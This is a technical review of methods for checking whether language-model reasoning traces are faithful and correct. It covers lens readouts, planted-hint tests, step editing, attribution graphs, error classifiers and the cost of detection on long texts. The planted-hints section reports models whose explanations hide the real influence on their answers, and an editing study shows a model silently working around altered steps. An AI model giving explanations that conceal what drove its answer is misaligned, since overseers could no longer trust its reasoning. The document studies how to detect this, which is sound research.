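| Type of question | Logit lens | J-lens | Wrong answer readable |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact | 89% | 92% | at most 5% |
| Two linked facts | 39% | 43% | at most 5% |
| Several deductions in a row | 53% | 63% | at most 5% |
| Putting objects in order from clues | 7% | 5% | 16–20% |

When the model was asked for the capital of the country with the Sydney Opera House, the J-lens's top word at the question mark was "Canberra", before the model had written "Australia". But on the ordering puzzles, the right answer was less readable than a wrong one, and the model seems to have needed to write out its steps.

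Zahedi and colleagues did not change the answers they found in the question, so they don't know whether the model used them. Another of their experiments gives a reason not to assume it did. When the model was asked for the capital of a city's state, the state was readable at the last token, but swapping it there gave the new state's capital in at most 8% of cases.

### Right answers from invalid traces

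Written steps are most clearly needed in problems that a program can check. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, trained small models from scratch on synthetic word problems with up to 15 operations and tested them on up to 23. A program has a record of which quantities each problem depends on, so it can check that every step uses the right inputs and gets the arithmetic right. All results are whole numbers from 0 to 22, and a model that always answered 0 would be right about 15% of the time.

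They also trained models on damaged traces, some with the words at the start shuffled and others taken from a different problem. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Traces in training | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | Exactly 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct traces | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 |
| First 10% of sentences shuffled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 83.9 |
| First 30% of sentences shuffled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 |
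| Traces from other problems | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 |
| No trace, answer only | 87.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 |

Without a trace, the model does well on short problems but solves only a quarter of those with 15 operations, so the written steps help it solve the hard ones. The model trained on other problems' traces writes reasoning irrelevant to its question and does slightly worse than the model that writes none.

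The traces with a shuffled start never pass the check, yet they help about as much as correct ones. One garbled passage is enough to fail a whole trace, but in the 10% condition 79% of the tokens are in their proper order, and the shuffled part still contains the names and numbers.

Even the model trained only on correct traces produced invalid ones on harder problems. Among its correct answers, the share with an invalid trace rose from 0.5% at 15 operations to 7.5% at 20 and 31.6% at 23. About half of the invalid traces at 23 operations look valid on their own and fail only when the program compares them with the problem.

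Luck accounts for part of this. At 23 operations, at most 2,470 of the 4,096 traces were invalid, and 750 of those, about 30%, ended in the right answer. Always answering 0 would have been right about half as often. The check is also strict about inputs, rejecting a trace if two quantities both equal 21 and a step uses the wrong one. Puduppully and colleagues caution against extrapolating from models this small to frontier systems, but a right answer is clearly weaker evidence of sound reasoning when the problem is harder than those in training.

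### Planted hints

Researchers have planted hints to test whether a trace names what mattered to the answer. The examiner asks a question with and without a hint, looks for cases where the answer changes to the hinted one, and checks whether the trace mentions the hint. For Norvik, the hint would be "I think it was three".

Barez and colleagues summarize the best-known results. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues reordered the multiple-choice options in a prompt's example questions so that the right one was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked that position even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models' explanations justified the wrong answers and never mentioned the pattern. In 2025, Anthropic researchers put an explicit answer into the prompt. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged this answer in about 25% of cases, and DeepSeek-R1 in about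 39%.

These models are long out of date, so the rates are weak evidence of how often current models would disclose a hint. The test may also be hard for any model, because adopting a hinted answer requires no calculation and so no written steps. A factor that takes the model fifteen operations to work out would be harder to leave out of the trace. The test also can't reveal influences that the researchers didn't plant.

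### Tests that change what they measure

Editing a step can also change how a model arrives at its answer. In *Schrödinger's CoT*, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) studied gpt-oss-20b on sums of two three-digit numbers. For 111 + 435, the trace adds 400 to get 511, then 30 to get 541, then 5 to get 546. They changed one number, such as 511 to 611, and checked whether the next result changed to match, in this case from 541 to 641. It did 39.3% of the time, averaged over the steps. Even when the model only had to copy the finished sum, it copied the altered one about half the time and otherwise wrote the original.

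These figures suggest that the written steps have little effect on the answer. But when Kang and colleagues let the model continue freely after the edit, it explicitly corrected the error in 73.3% of 60 hand-labelled traces. It carried the error through to a wrong answer in 3.3%. In the rest it reached the right answer without mentioning the error, either by making up a step that compensated for it or by ignoring it.

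They suggest that the model may rely on its steps in ordinary use but get the answer another way when it detects an edit. To test this, they made the change inside the network, one layer at a time. The model mostly gave the result that matched the edit when the change was in layers 5 to 19, and the original result when it was in earlier or later layers. They argue that an early change leaves the network time to detect the error and work around it.

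The early part of this pattern may have another cause. By the middle layers, a token's activations contain information gathered from other tokens, so swapping those activations changes more than one number. In a further experiment, Kang and colleagues tested the idea more directly. They recorded which tokens the network attended to on unedited sums and forced it to attend the same way on edited ones. As they had predicted, the model then followed the altered number more often.

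The model can probably do such sums without any written steps, so it can reach the answer another way. On a problem that it can't solve without them, an error edited into the steps may carry through to the answer. In the Norvik trace, the model can also get the answer from the source. If an examiner changes "two" to "three" in the first step and the model still answers two, it may have reread the source. Cutting the original trace after that step and forcing an answer would show whether the model had settled on two by then, without giving it an error to repair.

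## Tracing a step through the network's internal computation

Changing activations one layer at a time can show where an edit takes effect in a network, but not what the network was computing there. Circuit tracing attempts to show this by drawing an attribution graph, a map of which internal features of the network influenced which others on the way to one output token. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues developed the method at Anthropic in *Circuit Tracing* (2025), and Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free software that draws these graphs for popular open models, and said they only partially reveal a model's steps.

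### A readable substitute

Each layer of a language model also has a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which computes new information from what the attention heads gather. Its neurons are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

Ameisen and colleagues therefore train a substitute for the MLPs, called a transcoder. It has millions of units, called features, and training rewards it for reproducing the MLPs' outputs with as few active features as possible. Many features then correspond to something a person can name, such as the word "digital" or the start of an acronym. At layer $\ell$, the substitute computes

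$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\big) \qquad \hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Here $x^{\ell}$ is the information accumulated at the token so far, $a^{\ell}$ contains the feature activations, and $\hat y^{\ell}$ is the estimate of the MLP's output. JumpReLU sets a feature to zero unless its input passes a threshold, and the $W$ matrices hold the learned weights. The sum runs over earlier layers because each feature can contribute to the outputs of all later MLPs.

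The substitute copies the original model imperfectly. For an 18-layer research model, the largest substitute had 10 million features, about 88 of them active per token. It predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts, which excluded easy ones. The largest substitute for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features and a reconstruction error of 21.7%, compared with 11.5% for the research model's.

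To study one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues correct the copy by adding an error term at every layer and token, equal to the difference between the real and the estimated MLP output. They also freeze the attention weights and scaling factors at their values from the original run. The corrected copy gives exactly the original output on that prompt, though it may not compute it in the same way.

### From one token back to the prompt

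With these parts frozen, the direct influence of feature $s$ on feature $t$ is a product:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of the source feature and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of the connection on this prompt. Whatever enters a feature is the sum of its incoming edges. The graph starts from the words of the prompt and the error terms and ends at the candidate output tokens.

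Take the Norvik reasoning trace in which step 3 is "I'll count deals by the year they were agreed" and step 4 is "That makes three purchases." An examiner wants to trace the word "three". An invented graph might have these edges:

| From | To | Edge | Share of the target's input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature "the 2021 deal counts" | Output "three" | 3.0 | 60% |
| Feature "say a number" | Output "three" | 1.0 | 20% |
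| Error term | Output "three" | 1.0 | 20% |
| The word "agreed" in step 3 | Feature "the 2021 deal counts" | 1.2 | 60% |
| Error term | Feature "the 2021 deal counts" | 0.8 | 40% |
| The word "makes" in step 4 | Feature "say a number" | 2.0 | 100% |

The influence of a route is the product of its shares, so "agreed" accounts for 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%, of the influence on "three". If $A$ now stands for the whole table of shares, a program can add up the routes of every length at once:

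$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. In the example, 44% of the influence starts in error terms, where the trail ends because nothing in the graph explains them. For one of the real prompts, words in the prompt accounted for 61% of the influence, and error terms for the rest. With a simpler kind of substitute, in which each layer has its own transcoder, the words accounted for only 37%.

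A full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, so a pruning program drops the nodes and edges that have little influence on the output. The default setting removes about 90% of the nodes and reduces the share of the behavior that the graph explains by about 20%. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges often still remain.

### Checking a graph by changing a feature

A graph is a hypothesis about the original network. To test it, an examiner alters a group of features in that network and checks whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

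For the sum 36 + 59, the graph of Claude 3.5 Haiku had one route that estimated the rough size of the result and another that computed its last digit. Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of the features for the 6 in 36. The model answered 98, as if it had kept the rough size and added 9 to itself for the last digit. When they did the same to the 9 in 59, the same reasoning predicted 92, but the model answered 91. The graph correctly showed which route would break, but it did not always predict the resulting answer.

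Across many features, a feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing it. A broader test compared the effects of the same changes in the repaired copy and the original network. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The differences grew over further layers, and the predicted size of an effect could become badly wrong.

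Neither the graph nor these tests can explain why the network attends where it does, because Ameisen and colleagues froze the attention weights in both. When they asked for the acronym of "National Digital Analytics Group" and supplied the N, the word "National" had almost no influence in the graph. They suspect that it mainly affects where the network attends. For Norvik, the whole mistake may be that the network attended to "agreed in 2020" instead of "completed in 2021". A graph could show that information about the third deal reached the word "three", but not why the network attended to one phrase instead of the other.

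The substitute can also merge steps. On a prompt about capitals, the version with a separate transcoder for each layer produced a route through seven features that all represented Copenhagen. The cross-layer version reduced these to features in the first layer, which makes the graph easier to read but hides any back-and-forth in the network itself.

### Naming and grouping the features

A person still has to say what the features mean. Ameisen and colleagues labeled them by looking at the texts that activate each feature most and the output words it promotes. They sometimes started from automatically generated labels but found human labels more reliable.

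They also grouped features by hand. Three features responded to different uses of the word "digital", but only the initial D mattered for the acronym, so they treated the three as one. In a text about electronics, the same three features might belong in separate groups. They tried to automate the grouping with clustering, but no automatic method covered all the groupings they needed.

The simplified diagrams leave out necessary but uninteresting parts, such as a feature for "this is a math problem". Ameisen and colleagues did not measure how much of the behavior these diagrams still explain, and they leave readers to judge whether the groups make sense. Two careful examiners could therefore describe the same graph differently. The choice of what to leave out matters most when someone uses the diagram to explain an error.

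### Classifying steps by the shape of their graphs

A program can avoid this work by using only a graph's shape. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, asked whether the graphs of wrong reasoning steps differ from those of correct ones. They trained a transcoder for each layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and had the model solve logical expressions, arithmetic expressions and grade-school word problems step by step. Their method, CRV, has four stages:

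1. Draw a graph at the last token of the step.
2. Prune it to the parts with most of the influence on the output.
3. Summarize it as a list of numbers, such as the count of active features in each layer, their average activation, the density of edges, and the entropy of the next token.
4. Give the list to a classifier trained on steps labelled correct or incorrect.

| | Logic | Arithmetic | Word problems |
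|---|---|---|---|
| Share of steps that are wrong | 0.2% | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| AUROC of CRV | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| AUROC of the best other method | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| AUROC of a linear probe | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Correct steps flagged when CRV catches 95% of errors | 79% | 37% | 80% |

CRV leads on every task, but errors are so rare that it would be hard to use. Among 1,000 arithmetic steps, about 12 are wrong, and to catch 11 of them CRV would also flag about 366 correct steps.

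The comparison with probes is probably too favorable to CRV. The linear probe used activations averaged over the whole step, which can obscure the signal from the token that matters. On two of the three tasks, it did best at the layer that holds the token embeddings, before the network has computed anything. The probes of Obeso and colleagues, which read single tokens, did much better on their own task. Zhao and colleagues also didn't compare CRV with a model that judges a step by reading it. For the word problems, that comparison would have been awkward, because a larger Llama model supplied all the labels. On a sample of steps from the other two tasks, the larger model agreed with human annotators 84.1% of the time, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.26.

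What CRV can trace depends on which token its graph describes. A graph at the last token of a step shows how the network chooses what comes after the step, when the wrong number is already in the text. Zhao and colleagues also tried the last token of the previous step, which lowered the AUROC from 0.92 to 0.86 on arithmetic and from 0.76 to 0.69 on logic, and left it at 0.70 on word problems. Neither graph describes the token where the model wrote the wrong number, so CRV can flag an error without locating the computation that produced it.

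The classifier also transfers poorly to tasks it hasn't seen. These are the AUROC scores by training data:

| Trained on | Tested on logic | Tested on arithmetic | Tested on word problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.44 |
| Arithmetic | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.57 |
| Word problems | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| All three | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.71 |

Two of the scores are below chance. Training on all three tasks mostly restores performance, so an examiner needs labelled errors from the kind of text they are checking.

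### Correcting a step by changing one feature

Zhao and colleagues then used the graphs to repair two errors. In one, the model was solving 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). It correctly wrote 5 + 9 = 14 but then multiplied by 7 instead of adding 7, and got 98. CRV flagged the step, and the graph had an unusually active feature in the last layer that was associated with multiplication. They reran the model up to that point and set the feature to zero. The model then wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and got the right answer, 147.

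In the other case, the model treated the minus sign in −(5 + 36) as a subtraction from −1 and answered −42. Strengthening a multiplication feature led it to multiply 41 by −1 and answer −41.

They conclude that the error signatures are causally involved in the errors, but their experiments support a narrower claim. The classifier relies on the shape of the whole graph, while the repairs changed a single feature that a person had picked for its meaning. Switching off a feature that promotes multiplication should make a model less likely to multiply, whether or not the feature was abnormal. They report only two successes, without saying how many repairs they attempted, and call the result a proof of concept.

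The repair does not explain why the multiplication feature was so active. Finding out would mean following the graph back from that feature to the earlier text.

### Lines of code

In *CodeCircuit*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) applied the same approach to programs written by Gemma 2 2B, a small open model with 2 billion parameters. They drew a graph for each line of code and trained a classifier to predict whether the line was correct. They skipped prompts of more than 550 characters to keep the graphs manageable. The five Norvik claims take up about 180 characters, so a prompt that also included the question and even a short source article would exceed that limit.

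| Language | AUROC, trained on the same language | AUROC, trained on another language (better of two) | AUROC of the best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Java | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| C++ | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.59 |

He and colleagues describe the transfer between languages as robust and the error patterns as universal. The middle column doesn't support that, because a classifier trained on another language barely outperforms the best method that needs no training.

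Some of the success within one language may come from the labels. GPT-4o labelled each line by reading the code and was told that once a line breaks the task's requirements, every later line counts as wrong too, so later lines are more likely to be labelled wrong. One of the classifier's inputs is the total number of active features, which grows with the amount of text in the prompt, so the classifier could learn to flag lines near the end. The AUROC on Python rose from about 0.80 to nearly 0.92 as programs got longer, which is consistent with this explanation. A baseline that uses only the line number would test this.

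In one program, which searches a sorted list, the model wrote "high = mid" instead of "high = mid - 1", an error that can make the loop run forever. Switching off one feature in the middle layers produced the correct line. He and colleagues interpret the feature as a "greedy matching" habit, but this is again a single case, and people chose the label.

### Comparing the circuit with the written sentence

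CRV and CodeCircuit are designed to detect wrong steps. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) introduces CIE-Scorer, a method for detecting traces that don't reflect how the model reached its answer. It builds two descriptions of the trace and measures how much they differ.

The program builds the internal description from a few tokens in each sentence. It favors tokens that the model was uncertain about and that change the rest of the sentence or the model's next predictions when replaced. It traces a graph back from the last chosen token, with only the chosen tokens as sources, and a small neural network condenses the graph into a vector. For the external description, the program averages the model's activations over the written sentence at one middle layer, and another small network converts the average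 into a vector comparable to the first.

Each description becomes a network of sentences. Every sentence links to the next one, and to later ones in proportion to how similar their vectors are. The score is the Fused Gromov–Wasserstein distance, the cost of the best match between the two networks:

$$\min_{\pi} \sum_{i,j,k,l} \Big[\alpha\,\big(A_1(i,j) - A_2(k,l)\big)^2 + (1-\alpha)\,\|X_1(i) - X_2(k)\|^2\Big]\, \pi_{ik}\,\pi_{jl}$$

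$A$ holds the link strengths, and $X$ holds the sentence vectors. $\pi_{ik}$ is how much of sentence $i$ in one network the program matches to sentence $k$ in the other, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between links and vectors. If the distance exceeds a cutoff, the program flags the trace as unfaithful.

The table compares CIE-Scorer with a language model that judges the trace from its text, on reasoning by Llama 3.1 8B. All figures are percentages.

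| Type of question | CIE-Scorer: accuracy | Text judge: accuracy | CIE-Scorer: F1 | Text judge: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 69.0 | 52.9 | 60.8 | 59.4 |
| Common misconceptions | 78.0 | 61.1 | 71.5 | 67.3 |
| Algebra | 77.0 | 73.7 | 72.8 | 70.3 |
| Biology | 78.0 | 70.2 | 79.7 | 69.2 |

The leads in F1 are small except on biology. Judging by the fractions in the published accuracies, most of the test sets appear to have fewer than 100 traces, so the 3.3-point lead on algebra may come from two or three traces. CRV scored lower on misconceptions and algebra, and it ran out of memory on the other two sets with an 80 GB GPU. Tracing only selected tokens roughly halved peak memory use.

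The name "internal-external discrepancy" overstates what the method measures, because both descriptions come from inside the network. The external one consists of the model's activations for the sentence, not of what the sentence claims. Training on labelled traces also reduces the distance for faithful traces and increases it for unfaithful ones. A large distance therefore means that a trace resembles those that people labelled unfaithful, which is useful but isn't a direct observation that the model computed one thing and wrote another.

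The labels have the same limitation. Annotators assigned them from visible signs, such as reasoning that seems to justify an answer chosen in advance, and could not see what the network had computed. The links between sentences come from order and similarity, so they don't show causation either. CIE-Scorer would link steps 3 and 4 of the Norvik trace because one follows the other, whether or not step 3 influenced step 4.

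### What a graph can establish about a claim

A graph is best suited to answering one question about a claim, whether the model recalled a fact or read it. On the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the research model answered "basketball", and its graph had two main routes. One ran from "plays" and "sport" and promoted sports in general, and the other ran from the name and promoted basketball. Suppressing the features on either route strongly affected the answer but had less effect on the features on the other route, as the graph predicted.

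Similarly, a graph for "two" in the first Norvik claim might have a strong route from the source or from the firm's name. A graph for the $40 million might have routes from "They cost $" that promote prices in general, but none from any passage with an amount, which would suggest that the figure was invented. A missing route is weaker evidence than one that is present and survives an intervention, because the influence could have passed through error terms or attention.

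Each graph covers one token, so it suits "three" or "two" but not claim 5, which has no single decisive word. The graph for "three" leads back only to "agreed", which the model wrote in step 3. Explaining "agreed" takes another graph, drawn from the point where the model wrote it, and perhaps more after that. If each graph traces 60% of the influence on its token to earlier words, a chain of three graphs traces about 22%.

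None of these studies assembled such a chain for a paragraph. To try, an examiner could start with resampling, which treats the model as a whole and so doesn't depend on the substitute. If resampling shows that step 3 changed the answer, only the few words that set the counting rule need graphs. The examiner can then check each proposed cause by changing its features and letting the model finish the trace.

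## What length does to the cost and error rate of detection

Drawing attribution graphs for even one sentence is laborious, and most texts that people want to check are much longer than the five Norvik claims. Suppose the software writes a full report on Norvik with 300 claims, 15 of them unsupported. These numbers and all calculations about this report are illustrative.

### False alarms among 300 claims

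In a text with 300 claims, 15 of them unsupported, a checker that judges 90% of each kind correctly flags about 13 of the unsupported claims and about 28 of the supported ones. About two thirds of its flags are wrong. It still helps, because a person who reads only the 40 or so flagged claims finds most of the unsupported ones.

Length alone doesn't change the share of flags that are wrong, but it makes verdicts on the whole text unreliable. This checker raises at least one false alarm 41% of the time on a text with five sound claims, and is practically certain to do so on one with 285. At that length, a warning that the report "contains unsupported claims" carries almost no information.

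The base rate of unsupported claims may also change over the course of a text. In Chakrabarti's data for the largest Qwen3 model, 11% of claims were unsupported at the start of an answer and 28% at the end. With the same 90% checker, about 53% of flags would be correct at the start and 78% at the end.

In real texts, errors can be much rarer. *HalluPeer* (2026) tested detectors on 1,161 real peer reviews of scientific papers, in which annotators had found 20 hallucinations. A version of Qwen3-32B trained for the task found all 20 but also flagged 22.1% of the sound reviews, which left 272 reviews to read. Claude Opus 4.7 found 17 and wrongly flagged 0.3% of the sound reviews, or about three. The Qwen model thus found three more hallucinations but raised about 250 more false alarms. With only 20 cases, the difference between 17 and 20 could be partly luck.

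Citation checkers have the same problem. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) had a range of models judge bibliography entries without looking anything up. More than half of the entries were bad. The last column of this table shows the results recalculated for a base rate of 2%.

| Model | Bad entries flagged | Good entries flagged | Flags per real error at a 2% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
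| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91% | 15% | 9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 77% | 23% | 16 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91% | 70% | 39 |

On the test set itself, about 87% of Claude Opus 4.7's flags were right. At a 2% base rate, about 11% would be.

Giving GPT-5.1 access to databases raised the share of bad entries it flagged from 84% to 97%, but it also raised the share of good entries it flagged from 41% to 48%. Kim and colleagues explain that the model tends to flag an entry as soon as one lookup finds no match. It worked better to run a rule-based lookup program first and pass only the unresolved entries to a model. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, this method caught 99% of bad entries and flagged 3.7% of good ones. If 2% of entries were bad, that would be about three flags per real error. Kim and colleagues treat this result as an upper limit because they developed the program alongside the benchmark.

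### Pairs of claims

Contradictions are harder to detect, because 300 claims make 44,850 pairs. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of the consistent pairs, the reader gets about 450 false alarms for perhaps five real contradictions. For half of the flags to be right, the judge could wrongly flag only about one consistent pair in 10,000. A report twice as long has about four times as many pairs. Finding conflicts among three claims, such as two prices and a total that doesn't match them, would mean checking about 4.5 million triples.

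Giving a model the whole report at once doesn't remove this difficulty. *No More Free Lunch* (Singhal, Bertsch and colleagues, 2026) classifies tasks by how the number of small judgements they require grows with the amount of text. Finding the claims that contradict a given claim takes one comparison for each claim in the text, whereas finding all contradictions takes one for each pair of claims. The researchers trained the small open model Qwen3.5-4B on each of 22 tasks, with inputs from 2,000 to 32,000 tokens.

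| Type of task | Average score at 2,000 tokens | Average score at 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements grow in proportion to length (12 tasks) | 0.910 | 0.788 |
| Judgements grow faster than that (10 tasks) | 0.851 | 0.511 |

The averages combine very different tasks, including putting shuffled sentences back in order, so they don't show how much worse the model became at finding contradictions. A larger model's scores might also fall less. Singhal and colleagues also tried a design that needs less computation because it processes each document separately before answering. It scored almost as well on the first type of task, but 27% lower on the second, even at 2,000 tokens.

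The usual way to reduce the number of pairs is to compare only claims on the same topic. If the 300 claims fall evenly into 30 topics, 1,350 pairs remain, and false alarms drop from about 450 to about 14. But if the chapter on Norvik's history describes three purchases and the chapter on its finances adds up the cost of only two, the filter may never pair those claims. Pairing claims that name the same firm wouldn't help much, because nearly every claim in the report is about Norvik.

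*Privacy Washing* (2026) measured what such a filter loses. Its software looked for contradictions in two collections of privacy policies and sent a pair of statements to a panel of judges only if their similarity score was at least 0.5. The panel confirmed 32 contradictions in one collection and 79 in the other. A higher cutoff would have lost many of them:

| Similarity cutoff | Lost, first collection | Lost, second collection |
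|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 41% | 33% |
| 0.60 | 75% | 56% |

Many of the confirmed contradictions were just above the similarity cutoff, so there were probably more below it that the panel never saw. The software also used a classifier to score how strongly two statements conflict. Raising the cutoff for that score from 0.5 to 0.9 lost at most three confirmed contradictions in each collection. It is therefore safer to set a strict cutoff for conflict than for similarity, although a stricter cutoff is only useful if it also removes false alarms.

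Splitting the report among several checkers has a similar drawback, because no checker compares claims from different parts. If ten checkers each read 30 claims, together they cover fewer than 10% of the pairs. Covering every pair means having a checker read each combination of two parts, for a total of nine times the length of the report. Checkers can still catch contradictions between nearby passages after the split, but in ConStory-Bench the conflicting passages were often far apart. *A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint* (2026) tests this problem with four long documents, each with four planted contradictions between distant sections. Neither section is wrong on its own, and no single agent receives the whole document. Copies without the planted contradictions show how often a model reports a contradiction that isn't there.

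### What tracing costs

The reasoning traces that Bogdan and colleagues resampled averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens. Each of the 100 rollouts from a sentence writes the rest of the trace, which averages about half its length, or 2,100 tokens. Explaining one trace therefore takes 144 × 100 × 2,100, or about 30 million, tokens. The rollouts after one sentence also serve as the rollouts before the next, so this figure doesn't need doubling.

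AttriCoT deletes each sentence in turn and computes the log-probabilities of the remaining ones, which takes about 150 passes through the network and generates no text. The table compares these methods with the binary search that uses 16 rollouts per test to find where a trace went wrong.

| Method | Trace of 144 sentences | Trace ten times as long |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling at every sentence | 30 million tokens written | 3 billion tokens written |
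| Deleting each sentence once | 150 passes, 0.6 million tokens read | 1,450 passes, 61 million tokens read |
| Binary search | 0.3 million tokens written | 4 million tokens written |

Wei and colleagues describe AttriCoT's compute as linear in the length of the text because they count passes. Each pass also reads more tokens as the text gets longer, so the total number of tokens grows with the square of the length, as it does for resampling. The binary search's token count grows much more slowly, but the method is less reliable and needs a known right answer.

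Du and colleagues left out traces with more than 600 steps, 19% of those written in reasoning mode, because processing them would have taken too much computation. Their results therefore don't cover the longest traces, where tracing would be most useful.

Tracing a claim through a log of a given size costs about the same however many claims there are. At the prices Metropolitansky and Larson report for VeriTrail with GPT-4o, 300 claims would cost $360 to $636, compared with $495 to $723 for human annotators.

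### How errors build up

A model conditions each new sentence on the earlier ones, including the wrong ones. Suppose the false claim "three purchases" is claim 20 in a 300-claim report, and one in ten of the later claims builds on it. By the end, 28 more claims are wrong. If someone checks and corrects the report after every 50 claims, only three more are wrong.

Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, derives a limit on how reliable a long output can be. Let $Y$ be the right output, $\hat Y$ the model's output, $d$ a measure of the distance between them, and $\eta$ the largest distance that still counts as acceptable. For an output of $L$ tokens, the bound is

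$$P\big[d(\hat Y, Y) \le \eta\big] \;\le\; \gamma(L)\, e^{-\varepsilon L}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the smallest chance, at any step, that the next token makes the output unacceptable by itself. The factor $\gamma(L)$ is at most 1 and stands for the extra damage from earlier errors. The bound rests on these assumptions:

- Later tokens never undo an error, and errors add up.
- Adding the same token to two texts doesn't move them further apart.
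- Similar texts call for similar next tokens, and very different texts call for different ones.
- As long as the output is still acceptable, the chance of ruining it at the next step never falls below $\varepsilon$.

The first assumption rules out self-correction, so the bound is too pessimistic for reasoning traces, where a model can recover from an error as it did in the base-16 trace.

In another respect, the bound is too strict. Suppose that each of 100 tokens has an independent 1% chance of being wrong and that one wrong token makes the output unacceptable. The chance of an acceptable output is then $0.99^{100}$, or 36.6%, but the formula allows at most 22%. The error comes from $\gamma(L)$, which also counts further damage to outputs that have already failed. Without that factor, the limit is $e^{-1}$, or 36.8%, which is just above the true probability.

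If each claim in the Norvik report has at least a 5% chance of being unsupported, whatever came before it, the chance that all 300 are supported is at most $e^{-15}$, or about 3 in 10 million. This bound holds even if the share of unsupported claims stays at 5% throughout, so it doesn't imply that later claims are worse than earlier ones.

Majumdar also argues that errors do less damage in code than in poetry, because each part of a program depends mostly on nearby parts. He shows that $\gamma(L)$ is at least $e^{-c_1 L}$ for local dependencies and at most $2e^{-c_2 L}$ for dense ones. But the constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ are unknown, so $\gamma(L)$ could decay equally fast in both cases. He also notes that no bound of this kind can decay faster than exponentially, so the lower bound for local dependencies holds for every task.

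Majumdar adds that an outside checker can slow the decay by periodically inspecting the text and repairing any deviation. The proof assumes that the checker never makes things worse, and it shows only that the upper limit on reliability doesn't fall. A higher limit doesn't guarantee a better text, and he doesn't test the idea with a real checker. He expects such checks to work best where errors are visible locally, as with syntax in code.

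### Testing hundreds of steps

Longer traces also produce more false positives. An examiner who tests 300 steps, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, should expect 15 false positives even if no step matters. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction limits the share of false findings by requiring stronger evidence as the number of tests grows. If only one of the 300 steps matters, its result must be one that chance would produce less than once in 6,000 tests. With 50 rollouts per step, few real effects meet that threshold.

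Du and colleagues compared three ways of finding a step that changes the probability of the trace's answer by more than 0.1. They simulated traces in which that probability stays constant and traces in which it jumps once.

| Method | Flat traces with a false flag | Jumps of 0.15 found | Jumps of 0.2 found | Jumps of 0.3 found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing each step | 14–25% | 18–19% | 38–42% | 81–82% |
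| Testing each step, corrected | at most 0.2% | at most 1.3% | at most 4.8% | at most 33% |
| Pooling steps between changes | 0.01–0.04% | 46–54% | 73–77% | 96% |

The changepoint method pools data across steps. Testing each step separately would need an estimated 392 rollouts per step, instead of 50, to reliably detect a change of 0.1.

The simulated jumps suit the changepoint method, which assumes that the chance stays constant between jumps, so a test on real traces is fairer. Du and colleagues split the rollouts in half, picked steps with one half and checked them with the other. Of the steps picked by pooling, 97% to 99% passed again, compared with 10% to 36% of those picked by testing each step separately. An examiner who tests steps separately would therefore get a mostly different list on a second run.

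### Causes spread over many passages

Sometimes an error can't be traced to a single step. When Du and colleagues simulated traces in which the chance of error rose evenly over five steps, the changepoint method still picked out one step in 81% of them. When the rise took ten steps, it did so in 67%. Between 4% and 13% of their real traces showed signs of such a gradual rise, with the highest share in reasoning mode.

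Deletion tests have the opposite problem, because they miss contributions that are below the threshold. Suppose 50 sentences in the Norvik report each hint that the firm is buying aggressively, and deleting any one of them lowers the log-probability of "Norvik is an aggressive buyer" by 0.05, which makes the claim only 5% less likely. If the effects add up, deleting all 50 makes it 12 times less likely. Longer texts also repeat themselves more. When a number appears in the summary, a chapter and the conclusion, deleting any one copy can have little effect because the others remain.

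Wei and colleagues propose a measure of how concentrated the influences on a sentence are. If $s_j$ is the score of the $j$-th of $n$ earlier sentences, it is

$$-\frac{1}{\log n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} p_j \log p_j \qquad \text{with} \qquad p_j = \frac{|s_j|}{\sum_k |s_k|}$$

A sentence that depends equally on two of 100 earlier ones gets a value of 0.15, and one that depends equally on all 100 gets 1. The measure ignores the size of the dependence scores, so a sentence that depends on nothing in particular can also get a value close to 1 if its scores are just noise. Weaknesses in the scores also affect the measure, and Wei and colleagues list the scores' reliance on one-at-a-time deletions and linear equations among the method's limitations.

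If the influences seem spread out, the examiner can delete a whole chapter, or every sentence that states the same fact, and measure the joint effect. The answer is then, for example, "the chapter on acquisitions" instead of one sentence, but a more precise answer might be false.

### Remedies that have evidence
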